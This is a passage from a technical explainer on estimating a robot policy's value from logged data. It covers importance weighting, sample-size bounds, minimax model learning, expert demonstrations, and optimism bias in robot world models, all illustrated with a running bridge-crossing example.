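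The formula can also overstate what a log is worth. For a policy that crosses on 10% of its trips, w is 10 on the bridge and about 0.91 on the road, E[w²] is about 1.8, and by the formula the 1,400 logged trips are worth 770 of the policy's own. But if only crossings can fail, every failure has a weight of 10, and the log estimates the policy's failure rate only about as precisely as 139 of the policy's own trips would. The formula assumes that the noise is spread evenly, but here it is concentrated where the weights are largest.

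### Whole trajectories and single steps

In a task with many steps, the tester can weight either whole trajectories or single transitions. To weight a trajectory, the tester divides the target policy's probability of each logged action by the logging policy's and multiplies the ratios together. The environment's transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies, so the tester needs to know only the two policies.

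The product of the per-step probability ratios grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the logger picks the target policy's action half the time at each of 10 steps. On average, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the target policy at every step. That trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get 0, so only about 98 of 100,000 logged trajectories contribute to the estimate. With 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches, and a log of 100,000 has about a 91% chance of containing none.

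The ratio d/ρ for a state-action pair depends only on how often each policy reaches it, by any route. Suppose the ten steps are ten junctions that the robot passes whatever it does. The ratio for the target's action at each junction is 2, and half of all the logged transitions are useful. If instead one wrong turn takes the robot out of the area for good, only one logged trajectory in 1,024 includes the tenth correct turn, so the ratio there is 1,024 again. State-action ratios help when many different histories lead to the same states.

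They also require more knowledge. The recorded state has to be complete, and the tester has to find out how often the target policy would visit each pair in the real world, which depends on P*.

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 ways of estimating a policy's value from logs, in eight environments. Trajectory weights did badly on very long tasks, where a method based on ratios of state frequencies did much better. The researchers also took a short task with two similar policies and raised the largest possible trajectory weight to the same value in two ways. Lengthening the task made the estimates ten times less accurate, while making the policies differ more at each step made them a hundred times less accurate. No method was consistently best. The state-ratio method was hard to set up for image-based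 tasks, and on complex tasks, fitting a dynamics model and running the policy in it did significantly worse than the best methods.

### How large a log has to be

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about e^L samples are necessary and sufficient for a weighted average, as long as ln w usually stays close to L. Here L is the average of ln w under the target distribution, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the logging distribution from the target distribution. For the policy of always crossing, w is always 100, so e^L is 100 trips, the length at which a log contains one crossing on average.

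In this case e^L equals E[w²], but the two can differ greatly. One example, equivalent to one in the paper, is a task with 100 steps and two actions, where the logger picks the first action half the time and the target policy picks it 70% of the time. E[w²] for whole trajectories is about 2.8 million, which suggests that a log needs millions of trajectories to be as useful as one from the target policy. But e^L is only about 3,700. The average of w² is dominated by enormous weights that almost never occur, and taking logarithms reduces their influence. The theorem locates the threshold only roughly, because typical fluctuations in ln w could shift it by a factor of about 50 in either direction.

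*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the theorem to rare events and points out that this gap can be arbitrarily large, and that the mean squared error can be infinite even when L is finite. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of E[w²] instead. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, found that either measure gives sharper conditions than variation distance, which can barely change when the required sample size grows. In the bridge example, if crossings fall from 1% to 0.1% of the log, the variation distance between the log and the policy of always crossing rises only from 0.99 to 0.999, but the tester needs ten times as many trips.

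For a loss between 0 and 1, Cortes and colleagues limit how far the true average under the target can exceed the weighted average on the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·E[w²]·ln(1/δ)/n),

where M is the largest weight. For 1,400 trips with M = E[w²] = 100 and δ = 5%, this comes to 0.80, which is nearly useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. It takes 140,000 trips to bring it down to 0.07.

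If the weights have no upper limit but E[w²] is finite, there is still a guaranteed error bound, but it shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving it takes more than six times as much data instead of four times. E[w²] is not always finite. If the driver's and the robot's steering are both normally distributed, it is finite only if the driver's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the robot's. In a classification experiment with normally distributed data, learning succeeded fairly quickly when the corresponding ratio of standard deviations was 0.75. At 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

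### Clipping and normalising the weights

Many practitioners clip the weights, replacing every weight above some cap with the cap. This reduces the variance but changes the policy that the estimate describes. For the robot that crosses on 10% of its trips, a cap of 5 halves the weight of each crossing, so the estimate describes a robot that crosses on about 5% of trips, which is closer to the driver's habits. If g measures an error and is never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate. The reduction is largest in rarely logged places, where a cautious agent's undiscovered errors are likely to be.

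In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating the weights. Sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each example its group's average weight worked better. Larger groups reduce variance but add bias.

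Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by n. Suppose a log of 1,400 trips contains 20 crossings, each with weight 100, and one of them failed. The plain estimate of the failure rate is 100/1,400 = 0.071, but the plain estimate of the success rate is 1,900/1,400 = 1.36, which is impossible. Dividing by the total weight gives a failure rate of 1/20 and a success rate of 19/20. The normalised estimate is biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, but Voloshin and colleagues found it more accurate in practice than the unbiased one.

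Normalising the weights doesn't make up for missing data. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the normalised estimate needs about the same number of samples as the plain one. Normalising also discards the average of the plain weights, which should be about 1. A much lower average suggests that the log has too few transitions from the states and actions that most affect the estimate.

### Why the variance can look small

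Suppose the driver crosses the bridge on only 0.1% of trips, while the robot would cross on 10%. The weight is then 100 on the bridge and 0.90 on the road. A log of 500 trips has about a 61% chance of containing no crossing, in which case all the weights are equal. The common formula for effective sample size, (sum of w)²/(sum of w²), then gives 500, whereas using the true E[w²] gives about 46. If the model is exact on the road, the average error and its estimated variance are also both zero in such a log, however wrong the model is about the bridge.

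Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this weakness is general. However different the two distributions are, the estimated variance will probably fall below any given tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance. The proof uses astronomically large sample sizes, but the problem also appears at ordinary ones. In the example with 100 steps, they tried samples of up to a million, and the estimated standard error was a misleading guide to the real error.

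They also suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. If this share is below a threshold such as 1%, the sample is probably large enough. The check worked in the same example, but they also construct a case where it fails because one rare point has about half of the target's probability. It fails in the same way on the log without crossings, where the largest weight is only 0.2% of the total. A tester who knows how often each policy crosses can calculate E[w²] without using the logged weights, though counting the crossings is even simpler.

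### Weights that depend on the model under test

All of this assumes the tester knows w, but in a longer task d depends on the real dynamics. In the earlier depot example, the robot reaches the depot 95% of the time, while a model with p = 0.5 predicts 50%. If the tester calculates the weights by running the policy in that model, the model's mistakes at the depot count for about half as much as they should. A model that predicted the robot could never cross the bridge would give the depot zero weight, so its predictions there would not affect the test result.

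Suppose the robot earns 1 if it loads its cargo at the depot. Loading succeeds 90% of the time, but the model predicts 60%. The policy's true value is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and its value in the model is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, a difference of −0.555. An exact version of the simulation lemma splits this difference into an error at the bridge and an error at the depot, in either of two correct ways.

| Frequencies from | Later values from | Error at the bridge | Error at the depot | Total |
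|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | Model | −0.45 × 0.6 = −0.270 | −0.3 × 0.95 = −0.285 | −0.555 |
| Model | Real world | −0.45 × 0.9 = −0.405 | −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.150 | −0.555 |
| Model | Model | −0.45 × 0.6 = −0.270 | −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.150 | −0.420 |

The tester has to find out from the real world either where the policy goes or what it earns from there, because taking both from the model gives the wrong answer.

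The tester can sometimes estimate from the log how often the new policy would visit a place. A policy's visits to a place equal its starts there plus its arrivals from elsewhere, and the log records real arrivals. Suppose 20% of the driver's trips pass through the depot, mostly by another route, and 13 of the 14 logged bridge crossings led there. The depot's weight for the crossing policy is then about (13/14)/0.2 = 4.6. The tester doesn't need a model of the bridge to calculate this, but the result still depends on those 14 crossings, so it is about as uncertain as the failure rate.

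In larger problems, the tester can't balance every state separately, so many methods multiply both sides of the balance by a test function of the state and action, and look for weights that make the averages agree. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, use a single test function, the future reward that their learned model predicts. They criticise earlier work for estimating the weights from complete runs in the learned model, which may be inaccurate. Their method takes its transitions from the log, but the learned model still affects the result through the test function. Because the method uses only one balance equation, many wrong sets of weights could also satisfy it.

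The method alternates between refitting the dynamics model with the weights and improving the policy. It had the highest average score of nine methods on 16 standard datasets. A version that fitted the model only once, without weights, generally did worse, especially in mazes. Because that version dropped both the weights and the refitting, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of weighting. Three other ways of estimating the ratios also generally gave worse results than the full method, though in the mazes they generally did better than the version without weights. On one dataset, one of these estimators gave most transitions weights near 0 at first and near 1 later, while another increasingly produced only very small and very large weights.

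Statisticians are still developing methods for the simpler problem of covariate shift, where two populations have different input distributions but the same distribution of outcomes for any given input. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) gives a closed-form estimator based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, and reports excellent results in simulations and on rainfall data. A closed form avoids the kind of unstable search that caused problems with the ratio estimators. But covariate-shift methods can usually draw on a sample of inputs from the target population, and no such sample exists for a policy that has never run.

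### Using a simulator as an intermediate step

Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, obtain a substitute sample from a simulator and then correct for the simulator's errors. They split the weight into two factors,

d/ρ = (d_sim/ρ) × (d/d_sim),

where d_sim is the policy's occupancy in the simulator. The first factor may be large, but the tester has samples from both distributions and can estimate it directly, by finding the positive function f that maximises

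(average of ln f under d_sim) − (average of f under ρ).

For the policy of always crossing, the bridge contributes ln f − 0.01·f, which is largest at f = 100, the correct ratio. The second factor is harder to estimate because nobody has samples from d. The researchers use the first factor to reweight the real log towards the places the policy visits in the simulator, then estimate the second factor from the balance of arrivals in that log. If the simulator is good, the second factor is close to 1 everywhere, which makes it easier to learn.

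The method then weights the simulator's rewards by the second factor and averages them to estimate the policy's real value. A tester can compare this estimate with the simulator's unweighted prediction to gauge the simulator's total error for that policy.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments, using an altered copy of each simulator as the real world. In one, they raised gravity from 10 to 15 m/s². The method was more accurate than the simulator alone and than three estimators that used only the log. On a real robot arm, its mean squared error was about 60% lower than the simulator's, while all three log-only estimators did worse than the simulator. Its accuracy declined as the simulator became less realistic, and the decline was significant once the gap between the simulator and the real world passed 60%. The researchers also list high variance and the need for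 good coverage as limitations.

If the simulator sets p to 0.5, the second factor at the depot is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, a moderate correction. If the simulator makes the bridge impassable, d_sim is zero at the depot and no factor can correct it. The method can therefore correct for a simulator that is somewhat too pessimistic, but not for one that gives zero probability to places the policy would really reach.

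### Guarding against a whole class of weights

Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, avoid having to identify the right weights. They look for a model that does well under every weight function in a class W and every value function in a class V. Their loss is

L(w, V, P) = average over the log of w(s, a) × (expected V of the next state under P − V of the recorded next state),

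and the method picks the model whose largest |L| over all w and V is smallest. The differences are not squared, so the noise averages out, and the true dynamics have an expected loss of 0 for every w and V.

The guarantee requires the classes to contain, for every candidate P, one of the two correct combinations from the depot example. These are the real occupancy ratio with P's value function, and P's occupancy ratio with the real value function. With unlimited data, the error in the policy's predicted value is then at most γ times the smallest worst-case |L| that any candidate achieves. An engineer can check in advance that V contains every candidate's value function, since that doesn't depend on P*. If ρ is known, the engineer can also check that W contains every candidate's occupancy ratio. Nobody can check whether W contains the real ratio or V the real value function. If both are missing,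 the true error may exceed the bound by an amount that depends on how closely the classes approximate the missing functions.

Suppose the candidates for the bridge run from p = 0.3 to 0.5, V is 1 for a successful crossing and 0 for a failure, and W contains the weights for always crossing. The expected loss is (1 − p) − 0.95, so the best candidate is p = 0.3, with |L| = 0.25. Because the true model would have a loss of 0, this also shows that the whole class is wrong, which comparing likelihoods within the class would not. On a log of 1,400 trips, the standard error of L is about 0.09. If W contained only equal weights, |L| would be 0.0025, and the standard error would also be 100 times smaller as long as road trips added no noise. But if the value of the next state varied by chance on the road, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.003, enough to hide the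 model's error. The weights for always crossing avoid this noise because they are zero on the road.

A larger W protects against errors under more policies, but each added weight function brings its own noise. With enough of them, the largest |L| may come from a place with only one or two logged visits. The choice of W also affects which model is selected. In a simple control problem, the researchers found that with a small W the method selected models that predicted the value of one policy well, and that enlarging W shifted the selection towards models that were better for choosing a policy. If the model is a full table of probabilities and every state-action pair appears in the log, the method returns the observed frequencies, as maximum likelihood does.

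On a pole-balancing task with neural network models, the method predicted a policy's value nearly ten times as accurately as a model fitted by maximum likelihood. The researchers also tried it inside a pessimistic agent, which trained four models and penalised any policy that entered states where the models disagreed. With little data from an inverted pendulum, the agents whose models were trained with maximum likelihood or an earlier value-based loss did worse than the logging policy, while the agent that used the minimax loss did well. The researchers suspect that the other models were overconfident outside the logged data and that the learned policies exploited this.

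## What expert demonstrations reveal and what they leave out

Expert demonstrations can supply transitions that a log lacks, which reweighting the log can't do. For example, a driver who crosses a bridge every morning records the state and action that a cautious robot avoids. If the robot's models underrate a route that experts use, the experts' logs probably contain the missing evidence. They contain much less evidence about mistakes, because experts make few of them.

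### Learning from a teacher without deliberate exploration

Earlier algorithms with strong guarantees sent the agent to poorly modelled states on purpose, until the model was accurate wherever the agent could go. For a helicopter, that includes states that lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng replaced this exploration with a teacher:

1. Record a number of demonstrations and average their rewards to estimate the value of the teacher's policy.
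2. Fit a dynamics model to all the transitions recorded so far.
3. Find a policy that is almost optimal in that model.
4. Run the policy several times in the real world and add the new transitions to the data.
5. Stop if the policy's average reward is at most α/2 below the teacher's. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The agent is greedy, meaning it always runs the policy that performs best in its current model. Greedy policies can fail, but they don't try dangerous maneuvers on purpose. The researchers had flown many dozens of them on their helicopter, and none had deliberately jerked it back and forth as the human pilot did before the crash.

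The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and systems whose next state is a linear function of the controls and of known features of the current state, plus noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's value is at most α below the teacher's. The number of rounds and the numbers of demonstrations and test runs the theorem requires grow only polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, the length of the task and the size of the problem.

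The reasoning behind the theorem is more useful than its constants, which are far from practical. The bridge problem has only two actions and four states (the start, an arrival by each route and a failed crossing), but with α = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the proof's formula requires about 8 billion demonstrations.

With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so by the simulation lemma it predicts the value of the teacher's policy well. It must also stay accurate as the agent adds its own data. When there are finitely many states and actions, each state-action pair has its own estimate, which data from other pairs don't affect, but a linear model fits the same parameters to all the data, so data from unusual states might make them less accurate. The proof therefore allows an adversary to choose all the later states and controls. The true parameters fit the teacher's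 data better than any seriously wrong ones, by a margin proportional to the number of demonstrations. The probability that later data ever cancel this margin falls exponentially as the margin grows.

The proof also shows that the agent can run into errors only a limited number of times, because each visit to a badly modelled state-action pair adds data about it until the model is accurate there.

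Suppose the agent's policy does clearly worse than the teacher's in the real world. It did about as well or better in the model, since the planner could have chosen the teacher's policy instead. The model predicts the teacher's performance accurately, so it must have overestimated the agent's, and the agent must have visited state-action pairs where the model is inaccurate. Each unsuccessful round uses up some of the limited number of such visits, so the algorithm eventually stops.

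Suppose the robot sets p to the failure rate in the driver's 14 crossings, one of which failed. This corrects the model's underestimate of the bridge, whose estimated value is now 13/14, or 0.93, and the robot crosses. If the model also overestimates an untried ford, giving it a value of 1, the robot tries the ford first. It fails 40% of the time, lowers its estimate based on these runs and then takes the bridge.

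An unlucky log can still mislead the robot. About 3% of logs with 14 crossings contain three or more failures, enough to put the bridge's estimated value below the road's 0.8. The robot then takes the road and earns more than the driver's recorded average, so the algorithm stops without finding the error. The theorem's δ allows for such cases.

The teacher doesn't have to be good. Abbeel and Ng point out that the proof only needs the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are bad demonstrations that happen to visit good parts of the state space. For example, if a driver crosses the bridge and then gets lost, the crossing is still as informative about p as any other driver's.

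A competent teacher who always takes the road is less useful. The robot matches this teacher immediately by taking the road too, so the algorithm stops while the model still underestimates the value of the bridge. Matching a teacher only requires a model that is accurate for the teacher's policy and doesn't overestimate the value of the agent's own policy.

### What a pessimistic agent keeps of this argument

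The part about the teacher's policy carries over. Suppose the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics, and the demonstrations have ruled out every model that doesn't predict the value of the teacher's policy to within e. Then, by the earlier argument for pessimistic planning, the agent comes within e of the teacher on its first attempt. It doesn't need further rounds, and they wouldn't help it much. In Abbeel and Ng's proof, the algorithm continues only when the model has overrated the agent's policy by at least α/8. A valid worst-case value never exceeds the real one, so the pessimistic agent does at least as well on average as it planned, and its results give it no reason to visit the places it still underrates.

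The pessimistic robot also needs more crossings from the driver. After the driver's 14 crossings with one failure, the greedy robot crosses, and its own trips then add to the data. The pessimistic robot waits until the driver has made 22 crossings with no more than one failure, as calculated earlier, or fewer crossings with none, and it adds no crossings of its own while it waits.

Demonstrations can also show that the set of models leaves out the true dynamics. The driver earned an average of 0.93 per crossing, while the most favourable model in the original set predicts 0.7. In longer tasks, a tester can compare the teacher's recorded total reward with the total that each model predicts for the teacher's policy, although errors at different steps may cancel. A robot that earns 0.8 per trip and sees the driver earning 0.93 has reason to suspect its models even before testing them, unless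 the driver was reacting to something the log omits.

### What experts rarely record

At a failure rate of 5%, the driver needs about 280 crossings to record 14 failures. If 1% of trips use the bridge, that takes about 28,000 trips. A log can therefore contain enough data to show whether crossings usually succeed long before it contains enough to show much about what happens when one goes wrong, such as whether a skidding robot can still stop. Some failures may be missing altogether. If the driver always slows down in a crosswind, for example, its logs will contain no fast crossings in a crosswind.

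Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for agents that can't perceive some feature of the real world in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent trained in a driving simulator without emergency vehicles can't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it confidently drives on when it should pull over. They define a blind spot as an observation for which the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look that way to it.

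They trained agents on simplified versions of two video games and then added a feature that the agents couldn't see. In Catcher, some of the falling fruit became dangerous to stand under. In FlappyBird, some of the pipes required the bird to fly low. An expert, simulated by an agent trained with the full information, gave five kinds of feedback:

- a verdict on the agent's action in randomly chosen states
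- the expert's own action in randomly chosen states
- complete demonstrations, where any difference between the expert's action and the agent's counted as a possible blind spot
- demonstrations followed by a review, in which the expert ruled on each difference
- corrections, in which the expert watched the agent play and stepped in when its action was unacceptable

The labels were noisy because real states that look the same to the agent can be either safe or dangerous, and because two different actions may both be acceptable. The researchers estimated the noise statistically and trained a classifier to predict blind spots in other situations. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most warnings are right and few blind spots are missed. The table gives the scores in Catcher for situations the feedback did not cover. The strict expert accepted only the best action,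 and the lenient one objected only to serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Actions in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Demonstrations did badly because the expert moved away from dangerous fruit early, so its records came from states far from the danger. The agent had learned to move towards all fruit and would end up right underneath the dangerous fruit. Corrections came from the agent's own path, so they included the states just before a serious mistake. Feedback in random states covered everything, but the researchers considered it unrealistic to ask people for it.

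The researchers then let the agents ask the expert for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. In FlappyBird with the lenient expert, an agent that never asked scored −316. Corrections raised the score to −125, and unreviewed demonstrations raised it to −186. Reviewed demonstrations lowered it to −373, even though the review had made the labels more accurate. The expert had correctly judged the agent's actions early in each demonstration acceptable, so the agent continued without asking and reached dangerous states that no demonstration covered. Without the review, the agent treated every difference between its actions and the expert's as a warning, and asked for help early enough.

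A pessimistic robot's error may go uncorrected even when a supervisor rides along. The robot takes the road, which earns 0.15 less than the bridge would. A strict supervisor would object, but a lenient one probably would not, since nothing dangerous happens.

### World models that expect success

Robot world models learn largely from successful demonstrations, and several groups in 2026 found that these models predict failures poorly. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to predict success for actions that should fail "optimism bias". They altered successful action sequences in six ways, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object too early or tilting the wrist. Each model predicted one video for the original actions and one for the altered ones. A vision model then compared late frames from the two videos. If the object was in about the same place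 in both videos in most of these frames, the prediction for the altered actions counted as optimistic.

Nine of the 12 model configurations preserved fewer than half of the expected failures. Further training on successful demonstrations raised one model's completion rate on its normal tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure score from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger version of the same model started with a failure score of 12.8 and stayed there. This is what one would expect if the training had led the model to predict success without taking enough account of how the robot moves.

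The judge agreed with human annotators in 88% of clear cases. One weakness is that it would count a model as optimistic if the model left the object untouched in both videos. More importantly, nobody executed the altered actions, which Yang and colleagues designed so that each would necessarily prevent success under correct physics.

*World Models Dream of Success* used the same six kinds of alteration in LIBERO-Goal, one of four suites of simulated tasks, and did execute the altered sequences. Of 1,680 sequences, 1,196 still succeeded, and even at the highest severity just over half did. On a physical arm, early releases, weak grips and slips always caused failure at the severities tested, while tilting the wrist often did no harm. These results show that a tester can't safely label an altered action as a failure without running it. They don't overturn the *MiraBench* scores, because the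 robots and settings differ.

One released model was clearly optimistic even when tested against verified outcomes. It predicts a value for each action sequence, and values above 0.5 count as predicted success. It rated 79% of the 484 verified failures in LIBERO-Goal as successes. Its average value was 0.601 for the failing actions and 0.603 for the successful originals, so it barely distinguished the two.

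*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also found that existing models were consistently worse at predicting failed executions than successful ones. *WorldFailBench* moved, turned or resized objects slightly, choosing changes that altered a policy's real success rate. In one of its simulated environments, 95% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with a forecast that repeats the first image. The best model's error in predicting how objects moved was only about 10% lower than the forecast's, and two models did worse than the forecast.

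If a log contains no failures, a model's predictions about failure depend on its assumptions. A video model trained only on successes tends to predict success even for actions that would fail. In the same cases, a worst-case planner assumes the worst outcome its model allows.

### Why one action per situation is not enough

*World Models Dream of Success* includes a short proof of why successful demonstrations can leave a model insensitive to actions. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) a model's prediction of whether the task succeeds. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, so that a = π(x) throughout the log. Define a second model that ignores the action:

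h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

Because h and f make the same prediction on every logged example, they have the same loss. For instance, if the driver brakes whenever the deck is wet and never otherwise, a model that predicts success from the wetness alone fits the log as well as one that represents the brakes' effect. The steering example had the same problem because its driver always responded the same way.

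The proof shows that an action-blind model can fit such a log perfectly, but not that training will produce one. A neural network may apply what it has learned from related situations, and real demonstrators vary in how they act.

If a log contains pairs of examples with the same situation, different actions and opposite outcomes, a model that ignores the action can predict at most half of the outcomes correctly, because it must make the same prediction for both examples in a pair. Its log-likelihood loss on each pair is at least 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that gives the successful action an 88% chance of success and the failing one 12% has a loss of only about 0.26. Training on such pairs therefore favors models that use the action, but demonstration logs rarely contain them.

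### Executing altered demonstrations

The researchers' remedy, CureWM, creates approximate pairs. It takes a successful demonstration, keeps the actions up to some point, alters the rest at several levels of severity and runs each altered version from the same start. Each run's success or failure becomes its label. The researchers added 242 such failures and 580 such successes to 2,000 official training records and continued training with the original objective. A baseline model received the same amount of extra training on the official records alone.

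All the altered demonstrations used in training came from LIBERO-Goal. The table shows the baseline's result followed by CureWM's. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A false alarm is a successful run that the model predicts will fail.

| Task suite | Failures rated as successes | AUROC | False alarms |
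|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99% → 99% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model became much better at telling failures from successes, but it also raised more false alarms. The improvement carried over only partly to two other suites and hardly at all to LIBERO-10. Both models caught nearly all the real failures in LIBERO-10 because they rated almost everything there as a failure, so a low rate of optimism doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell failures from successes.

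On LIBERO-Goal, AUROC rose on average from 0.537 to 0.714 even among runs with the same kind and severity of alteration, so the improvement didn't come only from recognising certain alterations as dangerous. But AUROC hardly changed for some kinds, such as oscillating movements, and for tilted wrists the false alarms rose from 35% to 68%. Most of the demonstrations behind the test cases also appeared, unaltered, in the official training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that were new to the models. Optimism on those 53 fell from 28% to 11%, but they came from just three demonstrations. The CureWM model in the table was also the least optimistic of the four that the researchers trained. The other three rated between 38% and 43% of the LIBERO-Goal failures as successes.

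Tests on the physical arm gave similar results, though the automatic score seems to exaggerate the models' optimism there. The score measures whether a predicted image is closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. When a model adapted only to successes predicted the outcomes of 15 failing action sequences, the score classified 13 predictions as success-like. Three people who watched the videos without knowing which model had made them judged only 8 to be successes by majority vote. For CureWM, the score classified 6 as success-like, and the people judged none to be successes.

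Better predictions didn't make the robots better at their tasks. Average task success in LIBERO was 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for CureWM. In another simulator, extra training on altered grasps widened the gap between the model's predicted values for original and altered actions from 0.017 to 0.067, but the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training raised this to 26 but narrowed the gap to 0.034. Nobody executed the altered actions in that test, so the gap measures only how much the predicted value changes when the action changes.

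### Altered demonstrations and ordinary failures

An engineer might prefer to collect the failures that a robot's policy produces by itself. To compare these with altered demonstrations that fail, the researchers ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes and got 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failed altered demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful runs and the same amount of training.

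The comparison used the gap between the average value each model predicted for successful actions and the average it predicted for failing ones. The gap was 0.014 for the model trained with the policy's own failures and 0.124 for the model trained with the altered demonstrations. Training with the policy's failures lowered the predicted values of both successful and failing actions, so it did little to widen the gap.

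Shared starting points may explain part of the difference. An altered demonstration is identical to a successful one up to the change, whereas none of the policy's failures began with exactly the same action as a recorded success from the same start. The test also favoured the model trained on altered demonstrations, because the test cases were demonstrations altered in the same kinds of ways. Testing on the policy's natural failures might have narrowed or reversed the gap. The researchers also note that the two sets differed in the type and timing of the failures, and they don't conclude that policy failures are ineffective in general.

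Leaving out the successful altered runs also reduced the value gap in the main experiment, from 0.282 to 0.152. When the researchers kept those runs but labelled all the altered runs as failures, the gap was 0.103. A tester who assumes that every altered action fails can therefore make a model both more pessimistic and less accurate.

Including failed attempts in the training data can also help a model predict failures. Zhao and colleagues trained one model only on successful grasps and another on an equal mix of successful grasps and failed attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object. The mixed-data model had a lower error in predicted object motion on such failed attempts (10.5 pixels, versus 12.8 for the success-only model) and a slightly higher error on successful grasps (7.3 versus 7.1).

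### Which checks need only the log

Some of these methods use records that already exist, and others need new runs.

| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Comparing the expert's actions with the agent's, in Ramakrishnan and colleagues | The agent's policy |
| Having the expert review the differences | The expert's time |
| Altering actions and assuming that they fail, in *MiraBench* | New predictions, but no new runs |
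| Correcting the agent as it acts | Supervised runs of the agent |
| Altering actions and recording what happens, in *World Models Dream of Success* | New runs in a simulator or on a robot |
| Finding where a policy starts to fail, in *WorldFailBench* | New runs under changed conditions |

A tester who has only demonstrations and the model can still alter the logged actions and see whether the prediction changes. *World Models Dream of Success* reports such a check on another released model. Freezing the robot's actions, reversing their order or opening both grippers changed the predicted value by less than 0.01. This strongly suggests that the model's predictions depend too little on the actions, but measuring the error in each prediction would require running the altered sequences.

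The same researchers also tried repeating failures that were already in the log. The official LIBERO data contained 300 failed runs, which they repeated to add 822 records to the training data, as many as CureWM had added. Optimism fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%. Repeating the failures gives them more weight but adds no new actions to compare them with.

Some failures in new runs, such as skidding off a bridge, may leave a robot unable to try again. This is one reason researchers often collect failures in simulators. *ProWorld* (2026) did so because demonstrations "offer few examples of policy mistakes". However, a simulated skid shows only what the simulator's dynamics predict. If the simulator is wrong about how a bridge surface behaves in the rain, a model trained on its failures will learn the same error.

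## What logs from earlier versions and other agents reveal

A robot that now avoids the bridge may have had predecessors that crossed it, because their planners were less cautious or they hadn't yet learned to stay away. Their logs may contain the only real crossings and skids a tester can study. The tester has to account for whatever made each predecessor stop crossing, and for the possibility that a log from another machine reflects different dynamics.

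### Versions that stop after bad luck

Suppose each early version crosses the bridge until its first failure and always takes the road after that. This is an extreme case of Denrell and March's hot stove effect. A version that fails on its second crossing logs a 50% failure rate and never makes the further crossings that would have lowered it.

If the true failure probability is p, the first failure comes on crossing k with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), and the version's recorded failure share is then 1/k. The average share per version is

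sum over k of (1/k) × p(1 − p)^(k−1) = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

For p = 0.05, the failure rate averages 15.8% across records, about three times the true rate. About 19% of the versions fail within four crossings, and their records make the bridge look worse than the road.

Pooling the crossings removes nearly all of this bias. The average version makes 20 crossings and fails once, so total failures divided by total crossings approaches 5% as the number of versions grows. With 20 versions, this pooled share still averages about 5.2%. The average over versions is more biased because it gives a record of two crossings the same weight as a record of sixty.

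Pooling also works for other stopping rules. Consider the quantity

D = (failures so far) − 0.05 × (crossings so far).

Each crossing raises D by 0.95 with probability 0.05 and lowers it by 0.05 with probability 0.95, so the average change is zero. A version may use all its past experience to decide whether to cross again, but the average change on the next crossing is still zero. D is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. If the expected number of crossings is finite, the expected number of failures is 0.05 times that number. This holds even if engineers retire some versions after 30 crossings, or if a version gives up only after two failures in a row. An archive should therefore keep the number of crossings next to each version's failure rate.

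### A test that doesn't depend on why the crossings stopped

The exact tests described earlier assume that someone fixed the number of crossings in advance. Suppose a tester applies three of those rules in turn, rejecting the model after 9 crossings with no failures, after 14 with at most one, or after 19 with at most two. Each rule alone has a false-alarm rate below 5% at p = 0.3, but together they reject a correct model 8.3% of the time. The tester may not know what determined the length of an old log.

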